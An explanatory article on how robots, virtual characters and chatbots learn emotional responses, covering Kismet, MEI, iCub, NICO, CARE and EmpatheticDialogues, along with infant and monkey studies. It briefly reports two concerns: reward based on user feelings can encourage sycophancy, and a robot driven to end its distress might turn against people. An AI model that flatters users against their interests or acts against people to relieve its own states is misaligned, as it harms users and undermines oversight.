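# Learned emotional responses in artificial agents, and whether they can track people's emotions

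## What is a learned emotional response in a machine?

A learned emotional response is an emotional reaction that a robot, virtual character or chatbot acquires from data or from interacting with people. A scripted response is one that a designer set in advance for a given trigger. Both belong to affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with recognising, interpreting and responding to human emotion, and have uses such as tutoring, counselling and care for the elderly. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces the work on robots and on-screen characters back to the early 1990s. Early systems mostly used scripts, but much of the field now relies on learning, especially through large language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

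Suppose an agent asks a person how they are, and the person says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A scripted agent might follow the rule "if the user reports being well, smile and say you are glad", and so smile despite the tone. The designer can add a rule for flat voices, but then the agent will also offer sympathy to people who are merely tired or who always talk that way. A learning agent instead uses examples, such as voice recordings labeled by emotion or a history of how people reacted to its earlier replies. From these it may estimate that a flat "I'm fine" often accompanies low mood, and ask again more gently. If this person always sounds flat, more experience can correct the estimate.

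*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four audio language models, which take in sound as well as text, could identify both the emotion in a voice and the sentiment of the words. The study used a speech synthesiser to put sentences from Reddit into voices modelled on actors' emotional speech. One category paired a sad voice with positive words (the paper's example is "I am fine"), and the models got both right on only 0 to 2% of these clips. People also found the clips difficult. In a sample from all the categories, the majority vote of three listeners, who had to judge only the voice, matched the intended vocal emotion 64.6% of the time. Further training on similar clips improved the models significantly, which suggests that their earlier training did little to make them use tone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025)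 reports a similar reliance on words, along with a tendency to answer "neutral" even for sounds without words.

### Affect, and the three places to look for it

Affect is an emotional state described by its effects on attention, choices and expression. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly define emotion in AI as emotional states that form part of a system's internal representations and decisions. Whether a machine feels anything is a separate question that none of the experiments on learned affect settles.

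Researchers often describe affect with two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Fear is unpleasant and activated, sorrow is unpleasant and subdued, and contentment is pleasant and calm. A flat "I'm fine" is hard to interpret partly because a flat voice is decent evidence of low arousal but poor evidence about valence. A relaxed person can sound much like a sad one, and the words suggest a pleasant state.

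An emotionally responsive agent can have three parts that are easily confused. Its reading is its estimate of the person's emotion. Its own state is an affective variable, perhaps just a valence and an arousal value, that influences what the agent does next. Its display is what it shows through face, voice, posture or words. Not every agent has all three as identifiable parts. Lim and Yalçin note that some recent neural networks connect perception to behaviour without a separate controller.

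The parts matter because an agent can succeed at one and fail at another. It might correctly recognize the sadness behind "I'm fine" but play a cheerful jingle because it has no other response. It might also say something gentle that would suit nearly anyone, without estimating this person's mood.

Tracking means rising and falling with the person's emotion over time. Calibration also requires the level and the size of changes to match, and confidence to match accuracy. If a person's distress goes from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale and back, while the agent's estimate goes from 5 to 9 and back, the estimate tracks the distress but is badly calibrated. Judging either one requires something to compare the agent with, usually a self-report (what the person says they feel) or an observer label (what someone watching says the person feels, or how the watcher chose to respond). The two may well disagree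 when the person says "I'm fine."

### Kismet, a scripted robot

Kismet, an expressive robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, shows how far a script can go. It had cameras, microphones, and movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips, and it babbled instead of speaking. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, gives the table behind its reactions, which she derived from psychological theories about what emotions are for. It has nine rows, each linking a trigger to an emotion, a behaviour and a purpose. These are two of them:

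| Trigger | Emotion | Behaviour | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening or overwhelming stimulus | Fear, distress | Escape | Move away from possible danger |
| Prohibition, or the long absence of something desired | Sorrow | Display sorrow | Evoke sympathy and attention from the caregiver |

In the fear row, a person shakes a toy close to Kismet's face. The vision system registers an object that is too near and moving too fast, which activates a hand-written detector for threatening toys. The designer gave this detector an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000, each on a scale from −1250 to +1250. Stance is the tendency to approach or withdraw. Breazeal added it because fear and anger are close together on the other two scales, but fear prompts flight and anger prompts attack.

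Each emotion then receives an activation level:

*A* = *E* + *B* + *P* − *δt*

*E* is how well the current values fit that emotion's region of the three scales. *B* is a constant that makes some emotions easier to set off than others. *P* is a bonus for the emotion already active, which keeps the robot from flickering between states. *δt* is a decay that returns the emotion to its baseline within seconds. The emotion with the highest activation becomes active. Its threshold for changing the face is lower than its threshold for action, so Kismet looks frightened before it closes its eyes and turns away, which gives the person a chance to stop.

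The sorrow row starts with a recogniser that sorts tone of voice into praise, prohibition, bids for attention, soothing and neutral speech. Prohibition carries negative valence and low arousal, which favours sorrow, so Kismet lowers its head and looks sad. Five women, who spoke five languages between them, tried praising, scolding, alerting and soothing the robot. All of them used its face and posture to judge whether they had got their message across, and several felt guilty after a successful scolding.

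This design has a reading of the speaker, an internal state and a display, each with its own weaknesses. Breazeal showed pictures of seven of Kismet's expressions to 17 people, most of them 12-year-olds, who picked the intended label 47 to 83% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They did worst on fear, which some took for joy, probably because the lips curled up where they met the motors. In such a case the display misleads even though the internal state is the one the designer intended. The recogniser is limited because it sorts what the speaker is doing to the robot and has no category for what the speaker feels. It would most likely classify a flat "I'm fine" as neutral speech, and no row of the table covers hidden sadness.

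One advantage of scripts is that anyone can look up why Kismet did what it did. Lim and Yalçin observe that language models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of these older designs.

### Why a good response need not match

Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else is feeling, and affective empathy is having one's own state changed by theirs. In an agent, cognitive empathy depends mostly on how it reads a person's emotions, and affective empathy on how that reading changes its own state. The two can also occur separately in people. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) cites medical evidence that some people struggle to understand what others know or believe but respond appropriately to others' emotions, while other people show the opposite pattern.

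The empathiser may also come to feel the same emotion as the other person, which is called parallel empathy, or a different one that suits the other person's situation, which is called reactive empathy. *Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents* (McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues, 2008) gives the examples of becoming fearful when the other person is afraid, and becoming encouraging when the other person is frustrated with a problem.

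A frightened patient needs a nurse who reads the fear accurately, is moved enough to do something about it, and stays calm. If the nurse looked afraid, that would suggest to the patient that there is something to be afraid of. Fear might also turn the nurse's attention inward, to what psychologists call personal distress, an unpleasant, self-focused reaction that, according to *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents*, brings a motive to reduce one's own distress.

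Lim and Yalçin describe MAX, a virtual character that plays games against people. Players found it odd that MAX cheered when they beat it. But when they were frustrated and MAX made a calming gesture, their negative emotions eased.

*Modeling Empathy for a Virtual Human* (Boukricha and Wachsmuth, 2011) adopts the rule that an empathic reaction may differ from the other's emotion as long as it is compatible with the other's condition. Delight at a friend who has just lost all their money would break this rule, to borrow an example from *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*.

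How accurately an agent must track a person's emotions depends on its job. Schaich Borg and Read suggest that a program answering medical questions may need to know only whether the patient's feelings are positive or negative, whereas an assistant guiding a confused patient home needs to know in more detail what the patient feels, believes, sees and hears. Neither has to share the patient's feelings. A care provider whose patients must feel genuinely cared for is a harder case. By the criteria that Schaich Borg and Read consider, it would need real feelings of its own, though probably not the same ones as the patient.

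Tracking means something different for an agent's reading of a person's emotion than for its display. The reading should follow the emotion directly, while the display should depend on the emotion but often not resemble it. A nurse, for example, becomes more reassuring as a patient becomes more frightened. A score that counted only matching expressions would rank that nurse below one who panicked.

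### Where the learning comes from

An agent can acquire emotional responses from at least four sources. The person with the flat voice can illustrate each.

- Others' reactions to things. The agent sees the person's sister hear "I'm fine" and look worried, and it comes to treat the phrase in that tone as a bad sign. Using another's emotional reaction to decide how to react to something unfamiliar is called social referencing. A robot named Leonardo, from Breazeal's group, learned in a related way from a caregiver's voice that a Big Bird toy was "good" and a Cookie Monster toy "bad".
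- Human empathisers' choices. The agent has records of what sympathetic people did in such moments and learns to predict what they would do next. McQuiggan and Lester (2006), in *Learning Empathy*, took this approach.
- The agent's own states. If the agent's own speech slows and flattens when its battery runs low, it can take a flat voice in someone else as a sign of something like exhaustion. Lim and Yalçin compare a low battery to hunger, and overheated motors to being too hot.
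- People's reactions to the agent. It tries "Glad to hear it" and the person turns away. Another day it tries "You sound tired" and the person starts to talk.

An agent's learning method determines what it does with the information from its sources. In supervised learning, the agent trains on labelled examples, such as a recording labelled "sad". It predicts a label for each example, compares its prediction with the given label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many examples, it can label new recordings. However, it also learns any errors in the labels. If the labellers marked every flat "I'm fine" as neutral, the agent learns to label it neutral too.

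In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. Its policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to more reward over time more likely. Li and colleagues point to two difficulties with social rewards. Emotions have no measure as clean as a battery level, and after a long conversation it is hard to tell which remark changed the person's mood.

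A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. In doing so, it picks up how people comfort, tease and apologise, even though nobody has labelled those passages. Developers then commonly train it on examples of good replies (supervised learning) and on human ratings of its answers (a form of reinforcement learning). Li and colleagues object that a model learns from these ratings which phrases annotators like, not whether a comforting reply helped the recipient. Some researchers therefore reward the model according to how the user feels afterwards. They often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays a person and states that person's feelings after each reply. Any such reward can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

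## How do infants and animals learn what to feel from others, and can robots learn the same way?

Animals often learn what to fear by watching each other react. Researchers have documented this observational fear learning in birds, rodents, cats and primates. Human infants learn in a related way when they check a parent's face before approaching something strange. Roboticists have borrowed from both, partly because a teacher who only has to smile or frown needs no technical training.

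### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild tend to fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories mostly do not. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, describes a 1980 comparison by Mineka, Keir and Price. They put food on the far side of a snake and recorded how unwilling each monkey was to approach the food, along with other signs of disturbance. Most of the 10 wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the 10 laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only very mildly.

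The wild monkeys might have learned their fear from encounters with snakes or from other monkeys. Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues tested the second possibility by letting laboratory-reared monkeys watch others react fearfully to snakes. The observers quickly came to fear snakes too, and according to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* their fear had not diminished three months later.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the animals seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit, depending on the version. Monkeys that watched the tapes came to fear the snake and the crocodile but not the flowers or the rabbit. Since the editing changed only the apparent cause of the fear, the observers must have been readier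 to learn to fear some objects than others.

Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that this readiness comes from an evolved fear module. In their account, the module responds most easily to things that threatened our ancestors, works automatically, resists conscious control and has its own brain circuitry, centred on the amygdala. On this account, the monkeys learned to fear snakes, but evolution had limited what they could learn to fear. This limit may not apply to all animals, because several non-primate species learn fairly easily to avoid harmless things by watching others.

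Mineka and Cook also studied how fear passes from one monkey to another. In their first experiment, the fear of the monkey watching correlated highly with the fear of the monkey reacting to the snake. In the second, every observer showed distress during the first session, but only those that could see the snake stayed afraid in later sessions. The others got used to watching a monkey react to something they couldn't see. Since a single session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes in the third experiment, the lasting fear in the second may have been the observers' own fear of the snake.

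Like an infant or animal, a robot could let its own state rise and fall with a person's, which is affective empathy. Or it could use the person's reaction to assign a value to an object, and keep that value after the person has left the room.

### Infants at the visual cliff

The visual cliff is a platform with a sheet of safety glass over what looks like a drop. In 1985 Sorce and colleagues tested 12-month-old infants on one with an apparent drop of 30 cm. They chose that height because infants in pilot work had paused at the edge and looked toward their mothers. The mother stood on the far side and held a single facial expression, and the infant had two minutes to cross. When she looked joyful, 74% of infants crossed, and when she looked interested, 73% did. None crossed when she looked afraid, and few did when she looked angry.

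About a third of the infants crossed when the parent looked sad, according to a later account by the psychologist Walle. He also notes that few studies have compared emotions of the same valence, and that their results have often been mixed. If infants do respond differently to sadness and fear, they are using more than valence, since both emotions are unpleasant but only fear suggests that the drop is dangerous. A robot that sorted expressions only into good and bad could not tell the two apart.

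Infants also do not always act on a parent's expression. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from an infant-research institute at the University of Washington, describes a version with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly 75% of infants did not look at their caregiver, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway. Infants sought advice when they were unsure and otherwise relied on what they could see.

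The intensity of an expression may matter less than the emotion it shows. In another study, 81 infants aged 10 to 15 months faced the visual cliff while either their mother or their father encouraged them. The mothers' encouraging expressions were more intense, but infants in both groups crossed equally fast and with as much anxiety. The result gives no sign that more intense encouragement makes infants bolder, though other differences between mothers and fathers could have hidden such an effect.

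### Is the link between faces and feelings learned or innate?

By 12 months, infants treat a fearful face as a warning. Two links could contribute to this, one from an infant's own state to its facial expression, so that distress produces a distressed look, and another from a face the infant sees to the state that goes with it. Theorists disagree about where each link comes from.

On one view, caregivers teach infants to read faces by mirroring their expressions. The infant shows what it feels, the parent copies the expression, and the infant comes to associate the sight of that expression with the feeling. Hasson, Gaussier and Boucenna (2011), in *Emotions as a dynamical system*, adopt this account and build a robot based on it. They cite evidence that people involuntarily reproduce an expression while trying to recognise it, so parents would not have to mirror on purpose. The account rests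 on the assumption that the infant's feelings already produce particular facial expressions. Lim and Okuno, in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers*, go further by starting from social constructivist theories, according to which emotional behaviour itself develops through experience.

The opposing view is that biology supplies most of the connection. Its best-known defender is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who worked with an isolated community in Papua New Guinea. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), the roboticist Angelica Lim reports his finding that the villagers could match photographs of standard expressions to the situations that would cause them, such as a sad face to the death of a loved one. Ekman argued from this that six emotions are basic to all humans, a claim other researchers still dispute.

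Ekman's result is good evidence against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions, but much weaker evidence against mirroring. The villagers' parents could also have mirrored them as infants, and if distress looks the same on every infant's face, mirroring would teach infants everywhere to read it the same way.

Cases where mirroring is missing or unusual would provide better evidence. If mirroring teaches infants to read faces, those who get more of it should learn sooner, though the genes they share with their parents, or other differences between parents, could also explain this. Children blind from birth cannot see anyone copy their expressions. If they smile and frown in the same situations as sighted children, visual mirroring cannot be necessary for feelings to become linked to facial expressions, although voices and touch might still teach them something.

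Lim cites a study of people who had grown up in Eastern European orphanages with little attention from caregivers. They had difficulty matching faces to happy, sad and fearful scenarios, but not to angry ones. This supports a role for experience, although such orphanages deprive children of much more than mirroring. The ability to read angry faces might be innate, or the children might have seen many of them.

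Culture also seems to affect how much emotion people show or like to see. Lim cites a finding that Asian Canadians prefer smiles at 20 to 60% of full intensity, while European Canadians prefer 80 to 100%. So biology could determine which facial expression goes with happiness (tracking), while upbringing determines how big the smile should be (calibration).

In the most decisive experiment, caregivers would consistently respond to one emotion with the wrong facial expression, such as smiling whenever the infant is distressed, to see whether the infant learns the wrong meaning. Doing this to a child would be unethical. Roboticists can try it with a robot, but success would show only that mirroring is enough to teach the link between an emotion and an expression, not whether infants learn it that way.

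### A robot that uses people as mirrors

Hasson and colleagues worked in Cergy-Pontoise, France, partly within Feelix Growing, a European robotics project. They used an expressive robot head and a small mobile robot.

1. The robot makes a face that goes with its current internal state. It has faces for sadness, happiness, anger and surprise, plus a neutral one.
2. The person in front of it imitates that face.
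3. The robot's camera picks out small patches of the image around distinctive points, such as the corner of a mouth. A neural network strengthens the connections between those patches and the state that the robot is in.
4. Later the person makes a face first. The familiar patches activate the associated state, and the robot makes the same face.
5. The person watches the mobile robot move around and reacts with a smile or an angry face. The robot uses the recognised expression to give a value to what it is doing or to where it is.

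Ten people each imitated the robot for two minutes. Afterwards, the robot could recognise and mimic their expressions. The researchers tested this on 32 images per expression for each person, and success varied between expressions.

Nobody had to label any images, because the robot's own state served as the label. The robot didn't need a program for finding faces either. It learned to tell faces from the background as a by-product, since only a face changed in step with its own expressions. To keep the robot from associating the background with an emotion, the researchers made it stop learning when what it saw was out of step with what it showed.

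The fifth step is the robot's version of social referencing. For each place that the robot can recognise, it adjusts a connection by the rule

*Δw* = *ε* × *I* × (*D* − *O*)

where *Δw* is the change in the connection's strength, *ε* is the learning rate, *I* is how strongly the robot recognises the place, *D* is the output that the person's expression calls for, and *O* is the network's current output. This is supervised learning, with the person's expression as the label.

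Smiles and angry faces train separate sets of connections. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the robot recognises a place perfectly (*I* = 1), and a person smiles there twice. The "good" connection goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If the person then looks angry in the same place, the "bad" connection goes from 0 to 0.5, and the robot still has a record of both reactions. If a single connection covered both, with +1 for a smile and −1 for anger, the third reaction would take it from 0.75 to about −0.13. The place would then look almost neutral, with no trace of the conflicting reactions.

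The researchers used the expressions in two ways. In the first, a smile meant "keep going that way" and an angry face meant "not that way". After three to five minutes of teaching, the robot could reach a chosen spot from every starting position they tried. It learned more from smiles than from angry faces, probably because a smile picks out one direction while an angry face only rules one out.

In the second, the expression applied to the place itself. The robot learned to predict which expression it would see there and steered by how the prediction changed as it moved, turning if predicted anger rose. It avoided a "dangerous" zone after a single interaction. Hasson and colleagues also report that the approach worked on a robot arm, which learned to reach for objects and avoid obstacles, a case closer to the toy snake.

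Robots, like infants, can have trouble telling what an expression refers to. When a person frowns at a robot that is leaving a place it needs, the frown could mean "wrong direction" or "bad place". The robot may learn both when the person meant only the first. The researchers suggest that the robot judge actions by the moment an expression appears, and places by the expression's whole duration. The robot would then give a place a clear value only if people reacted to it consistently.

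### Robots taught by voice, by imitation and by approval

MEI, short for "multimodal emotional intelligence", is a robot that Lim and Okuno taught by voice. It starts with two bodily states: flourishing, when its battery, motors and temperature are in order, and distress, when they are not. People spoke to it in the sing-song style that adults use with infants, comforting it when it was in distress and praising it when it was flourishing. MEI synchronised its voice and movements with theirs and built a statistical model of how people sounded in each state.

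When the researchers then played the robot unfamiliar voices, it associated happy ones with flourishing 90% of the time and sad ones with distress 84% of the time. Its training, which used only speech meant to catch an infant's attention, also allowed it to recognise fear in adult voices.

MEI describes a voice by its speed, intensity, irregularity and extent, and it can apply the same four quantities to a gesture or a walk, so it can be used to express emotion as well as read it. In *Robots grow up*, Lim describes how a robot's expression of distress depended on its caregivers' behaviour. If they said "poor robot" in a slow, sorrowful voice, the robot later expressed distress slowly and softly, much like sadness. If they scolded it, it later expressed distress in the abrupt, intense way that people associate with anger. A low battery could therefore produce either display, and a stranger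 might well misread the scolded robot even though it had learned what its caregivers taught it.

The iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, learned facial expressions from rewards based on how closely people's imitations of it matched their own original expressions. *iCub* (Churamani, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which was first presented at a workshop in 2016. A user makes a face, and the robot responds with whichever of its seven light-up expressions it estimates will bring the highest reward. The user then copies the robot. If the copy resembles the user's original face, the robot must have chosen well, so it receives a reward near +2. If the copy looks very different, the reward is near −2. The robot needed more than 100 interactions with each user to learn meaningful expressions.

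The Hamburg group had their next robot, NICO, learn from people's approval instead of by copying them. In *Teaching Emotion Expressions to a Human Companion Robot using Deep Neural Architectures*, Churamani, Kerzel and colleagues first tested whether people could read the robot's light-up face. They recruited 20 participants but excluded four who already knew the robot. At least 75% of the rest recognised happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and the neutral face. People often mistook fear for surprise and recognised disgust poorly, so the researchers dropped both expressions.

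Then ten new people taught NICO which face to show. Each expressed the five emotions ten times, and responded with a happy face when the robot chose correctly and an angry face when it didn't. When NICO started afresh with each of the first five people, it learned at most two emotions from most of them. When it carried its learning over from one person to the next, it had learned two emotions after the first person and four after the fifth. It learned all five only after another 100 rounds of simulated training on labelled photographs.

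A separate program, rather than the people in this experiment, determined most of what the robot learned. The program, trained beforehand on about 1,000 images per emotion, identified what each person was expressing and supplied the answer that NICO should learn. The person's smile or frown determined how many times the network practised the example, 10 for a smile and 100 for a frown.

The later version of NICO has something closer to a state of its own. In *Learning Empathy-Driven Emotion Expressions using Affective Modulations*, Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2018) gave it a memory of the emotions a user has shown during the interaction, and a mood that combines this memory with the user's latest expression. If the memory is mostly negative, new negative expressions affect the mood more. NICO shows its mood on its face, and can produce mixtures such as anger with some sadness.

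Six people each acted out a story for the robot NICO in 21 short pieces and rewarded it when its facial expression seemed appropriate. They then acted out a second story in 10 pieces and judged each of NICO's responses, as did 10 observers who watched recordings. The observers rated the robot more highly than the participants did. The two groups agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, the participant found NICO's response inappropriate and all the observers disagreed.

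The researchers suggest that in such cases people's faces did not convey what they intended. Observers judged NICO against the face they saw, while participants judged it against the emotion they meant to show. Since participants were acting from a script, even they were not reporting what they felt. The mood smooths out odd moments, which helps if the camera misreads one expression, but it responds late if the person's feelings change suddenly.

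### How far the comparison with infants holds

All of these robots depend on people to imitate them accurately. Hasson and colleagues explicitly treat the parent as a mirror. Their robot can use timing to detect when nobody is imitating it, but someone who promptly smiled at every sad face would pass this check and teach it that smiles mean sadness. With the iCub, a user who copied the robot carelessly would give it the wrong reward. Real parents also don't always mirror their infants, and often respond to distress with a soothing face. Infants evidently cope with this, but the experiments did little to test whether robots can.

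The range of expressions is also narrow. Most of the robots learned from people posing five to seven emotions on request in front of a camera. Some of the evidence on infants has a similar limitation, since the mothers at the visual cliff held a fixed expression. A face that shifts between worry and amusement during an ordinary conversation would be a harder test for both infants and robots.

Then there is the matter of how much the designers had settled before any learning began.

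| Robot | Fixed in advance | Learned from people |
|---|---|---|
| The French robot | Its internal states and a face for each | What those faces look like on a person, and which places are good or bad |
| MEI | What counts as flourishing or distress | How each state sounds |
| iCub | Seven faces, and a program that extracts facial features | Which face copies the user's |
| NICO, 2017 | Five faces, and a program that recognises emotions | Which face goes with each recognised emotion |
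| NICO, 2018 | How mood forms, and rules for what each emotion should look like | Which faces people find appropriate |

The French robot's frustration is a good example of a designed state. Its level rises when the robot gets further from its goal and falls when it gets closer:

*f* = *f*₀ + *R* − *P* + *ε*

*f*₀ is the previous level of frustration, *R* is how much progress the robot has just lost, *P* is how much it has just gained, and *ε* is a small constant that makes frustration rise slowly when the robot stands still. Reaching the goal resets the level. When the researchers put an obstacle on the robot's "water", its frustration passed a threshold and it left to find "food" instead. This works well, but the designers wrote the formula and chose to connect frustration with an angry face, and the robot learned only how to recognise that face on others.

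Infants and monkeys also start with some built-in tendencies. Newborns cry when they are hungry, and the monkeys were ready to fear snakes but not flowers. Unlike the French robot's, their built-in tendencies help them learn selectively. The robot would learn to avoid flowers as readily as snakes if someone frowned at the right moment. It also had no way to disregard a fearful face, as the infants did at the shallow cliff because they could see that the ground was safe. A robot that weighed a person's reaction against its own evidence would be less easily misled by a nervous or careless teacher.

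Most of these experiments date from the 2010s, and language models have since drawn much of the field's attention. Looking back in 2026, Lim and Yalçin describe MEI as a basic version of a robot with feelings of its own. They think fuller emotional development would take extensive learning, from bodily states up to complex expressions and concepts. They also doubt that anyone should attempt it. A robot that really suffered would raise a moral problem, and one with a strong drive to end its distress might turn against whatever caused it, including people.

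Robots have one advantage over infants because a new robot can start with a copy of what another has learned. The new robot would also inherit the emotional responses that the first one learned from its caregivers. For example, if they had scolded the first robot whenever its battery ran low, and it had learned to sound angry at those times, every robot that started from the copy would also sound angry when it needed charging.

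## Can an agent learn empathy by copying human observers?

Robots such as MEI and NICO learned from people who were reacting to the robot. An agent can also learn to copy how one person responds to another. McQuiggan and Lester took this approach in 2006 with their system CARE (Companion-Assisted Reactive Empathizer) because they thought psychologists did not yet understand empathy well enough for anyone to write its rules by hand.

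### The treasure hunt

Twenty-five people each spent seven minutes looking for treasure boxes in a virtual world while a companion character followed them. The hunters did not know that one of six people in another room was choosing the companion's emotions. This hidden empathiser watched the hunt on a screen and could pick excited, joyful, relaxed, fearful, frustrated or sad. If the empathiser picked "frustrated", the companion slumped, shook its head and played a recorded line about how frustrating things had become. Software controlled the companion's walking, so the empathiser only had to choose its emotions.

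Some versions of the world had treasure in plain view and others hid most of it, so that the hunters would feel a range of emotions. In one recurring situation, a hunter had 30 seconds left and too few points, had found nothing for over a minute, and wandered back to a beach they had already found empty, and the empathiser picked "frustrated".

Meanwhile the software recorded 192 features of the situation, several hundred times a minute. They covered time (how long since the last treasure), place (whether the hunter had been to the docks yet) and apparent intentions (whether the hunter was heading for a valuable box). One classifier learned from all these records when to respond. Another learned which emotion to show, using only the records from moments when an empathiser had chosen one.

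McQuiggan and Lester tried two standard methods for each job. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether more than a minute has passed since the last treasure, with a prediction at the end of each path. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by a factor for each one. Suppose empathisers respond in 10% of moments, so the odds of a response are 1 to 9. If a long wait is three times as common in those moments as in others, and a return to an empty beach is twice as common, then when both are present the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, or a probability of 40%. The method is called naive because it assumes that the features are independent. A hunter who keeps returning to empty beaches also tends to wait longer for treasure, so the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

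The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve. A classifier gives each moment a score, and the companion responds if the score is above a threshold. With a low threshold, the companion catches most of the moments when the empathiser responded but also raises many false alarms. The curve plots the share of real responses caught against the share of other moments wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random moment when the empathiser responded scores higher than a random moment when they did not. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

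| What the classifier predicted | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| When to respond | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Whether to show excitement | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Whether to show fear | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Naive Bayes did better than the decision tree on all six emotions, and the tree was barely better than guessing on excitement. This is probably because there were too few examples. Empathisers rarely used some emotions, such as sadness, and a tree divides its examples into smaller groups with every question.

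A companion can have an area of 0.89 and still give many unwanted responses. Suppose the empathisers responded in 20 of 1,000 moments, and the threshold flags 15 of those and 15% of the other 980. The companion would then respond 162 times, including 147 times when the empathisers did not.

### What the scores measure

CARE's labels were the empathisers' choices, so a high score means agreement with six observers. McQuiggan and Lester deliberately kept those observers from seeing the hunters' faces or hearing their voices, because the finished companion would not have that information either. As a result, a hunter laughing at their own bad luck and one close to giving up would probably get the same label if both went back to the empty beach. The evaluation did not compare the classifiers' output with anything the hunters said they felt. In interviews, hunters often described the companion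 as providing "emotional commentary", which sounds more like a response to the game than to them.

The labels also reflected the observers' habits. Three of the six empathisers were women, and they made a disproportionate share of the empathetic choices. How often the companion responds therefore depends partly on who the empathisers were. Some empathisers wanted up to four more emotions to choose from, so some of their choices must have been the closest available emotion.

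Another problem is how the researchers tested the classifiers. They divided the data into ten equal parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They did not report keeping each hunter's records together. Records made a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so if a hunter's records were split between parts, a test record would usually have had a near-copy in the training data. A classifier can do well on such a test by recognising a particular hunt, so the score is weak evidence of how it would do with a new hunter. To test that, the researchers needed to set aside all of a hunter's records at once. Setting aside all of one empathiser's sessions would have tested whether the classifiers had learned anything that another empathiser would agree with.

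### Asking the person who receives the empathy

Two years later, McQuiggan and colleagues replaced the hidden observers with reports from the people themselves. Thirty-five students played Crystal Island, an educational game about finding the source of an infectious disease. When a student approached one of six characters, the character asked how they felt, and the student chose from ten emotions. Some characters always gave parallel replies, such as saying they felt frustrated too. Others always gave reactive replies, such as saying they were sure the student could do it. The student then rated the reply from 1 (no help at all) to 4 (feeling a lot better).

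The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a well-rated reply had been parallel or reactive. Always guessing "reactive" would be right for 52% of the replies rated 4. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on these top-rated replies.

| Information used | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Situation in the game | 75% | 73% |
| Situation and reported emotion | 87% | 74% |
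| Situation, emotion, heart rate and skin conductance | 95% | 75% |
| Situation, emotion and personal characteristics | 98% | 74% |

The personal characteristics included age, gender, and questionnaire scores for empathy and for attitudes to achievement. At face value, the tree's results mean an agent can choose the right kind of empathy much better if it knows both what a person feels and these characteristics.

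The classifiers may have predicted the replies without learning empathy. Each character gave only one kind of reply, so a classifier could succeed by working out which character the student was talking to, and the situation data included the student's location. Age and questionnaire scores, which stay the same all session, could similarly identify individual students. The data contained 2,505 top-rated replies, about two a minute for every student for the full 35 minutes. That rate is hard to reconcile with conversations of several steps, so some replies probably appear more than once. A decision tree can memorise such repeats. Naive Bayes is much less able to, and its accuracy hardly changed with the amount of information it had.

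Students rated about half of the replies 1 or 2, and the researchers left these out of the training data. The researchers doubted that switching a bad reply from parallel to reactive empathy would have helped, and suggested that a confused student might have preferred a hint. A classifier that chooses only between parallel and reactive empathy can't learn that a student wants neither.

### From six emotions to whole sentences

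An agent trained on enough written conversations can copy what empathisers say as well as which emotion they choose. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues collected 24,850 short conversations from 810 online workers for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. One worker, the speaker, picked one of 32 emotions, wrote a description of a time they had felt it, and then discussed it with another worker, the listener. The listener saw neither the emotion nor the written description, so had to infer the feeling from the conversation. The dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, became a standard resource for training and testing chatbots.

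The researchers started with models that had learned to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, then trained them further to predict what the listeners said. Other online workers rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. After the further training, the average rating rose from 2.31 to 3.25 for models that write their own replies, and from 2.82 to 3.76 for models that pick a reply from a collection. The listeners' real replies scored 4.19.

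Much of the improvement came from the sentences themselves. Letting the Reddit-trained model that picks replies choose from the EmpatheticDialogues listeners' sentences, with no further training, raised its rating from 2.82 to 3.45, about two thirds of the total gain. Adding a guess at the speaker's emotion to a larger version's input raised its rating from 3.71 to 3.93, but adding a guess at the topic instead raised it at least as much, to 4.03. So it is doubtful that these models became more empathetic mainly by getting better at reading emotions.

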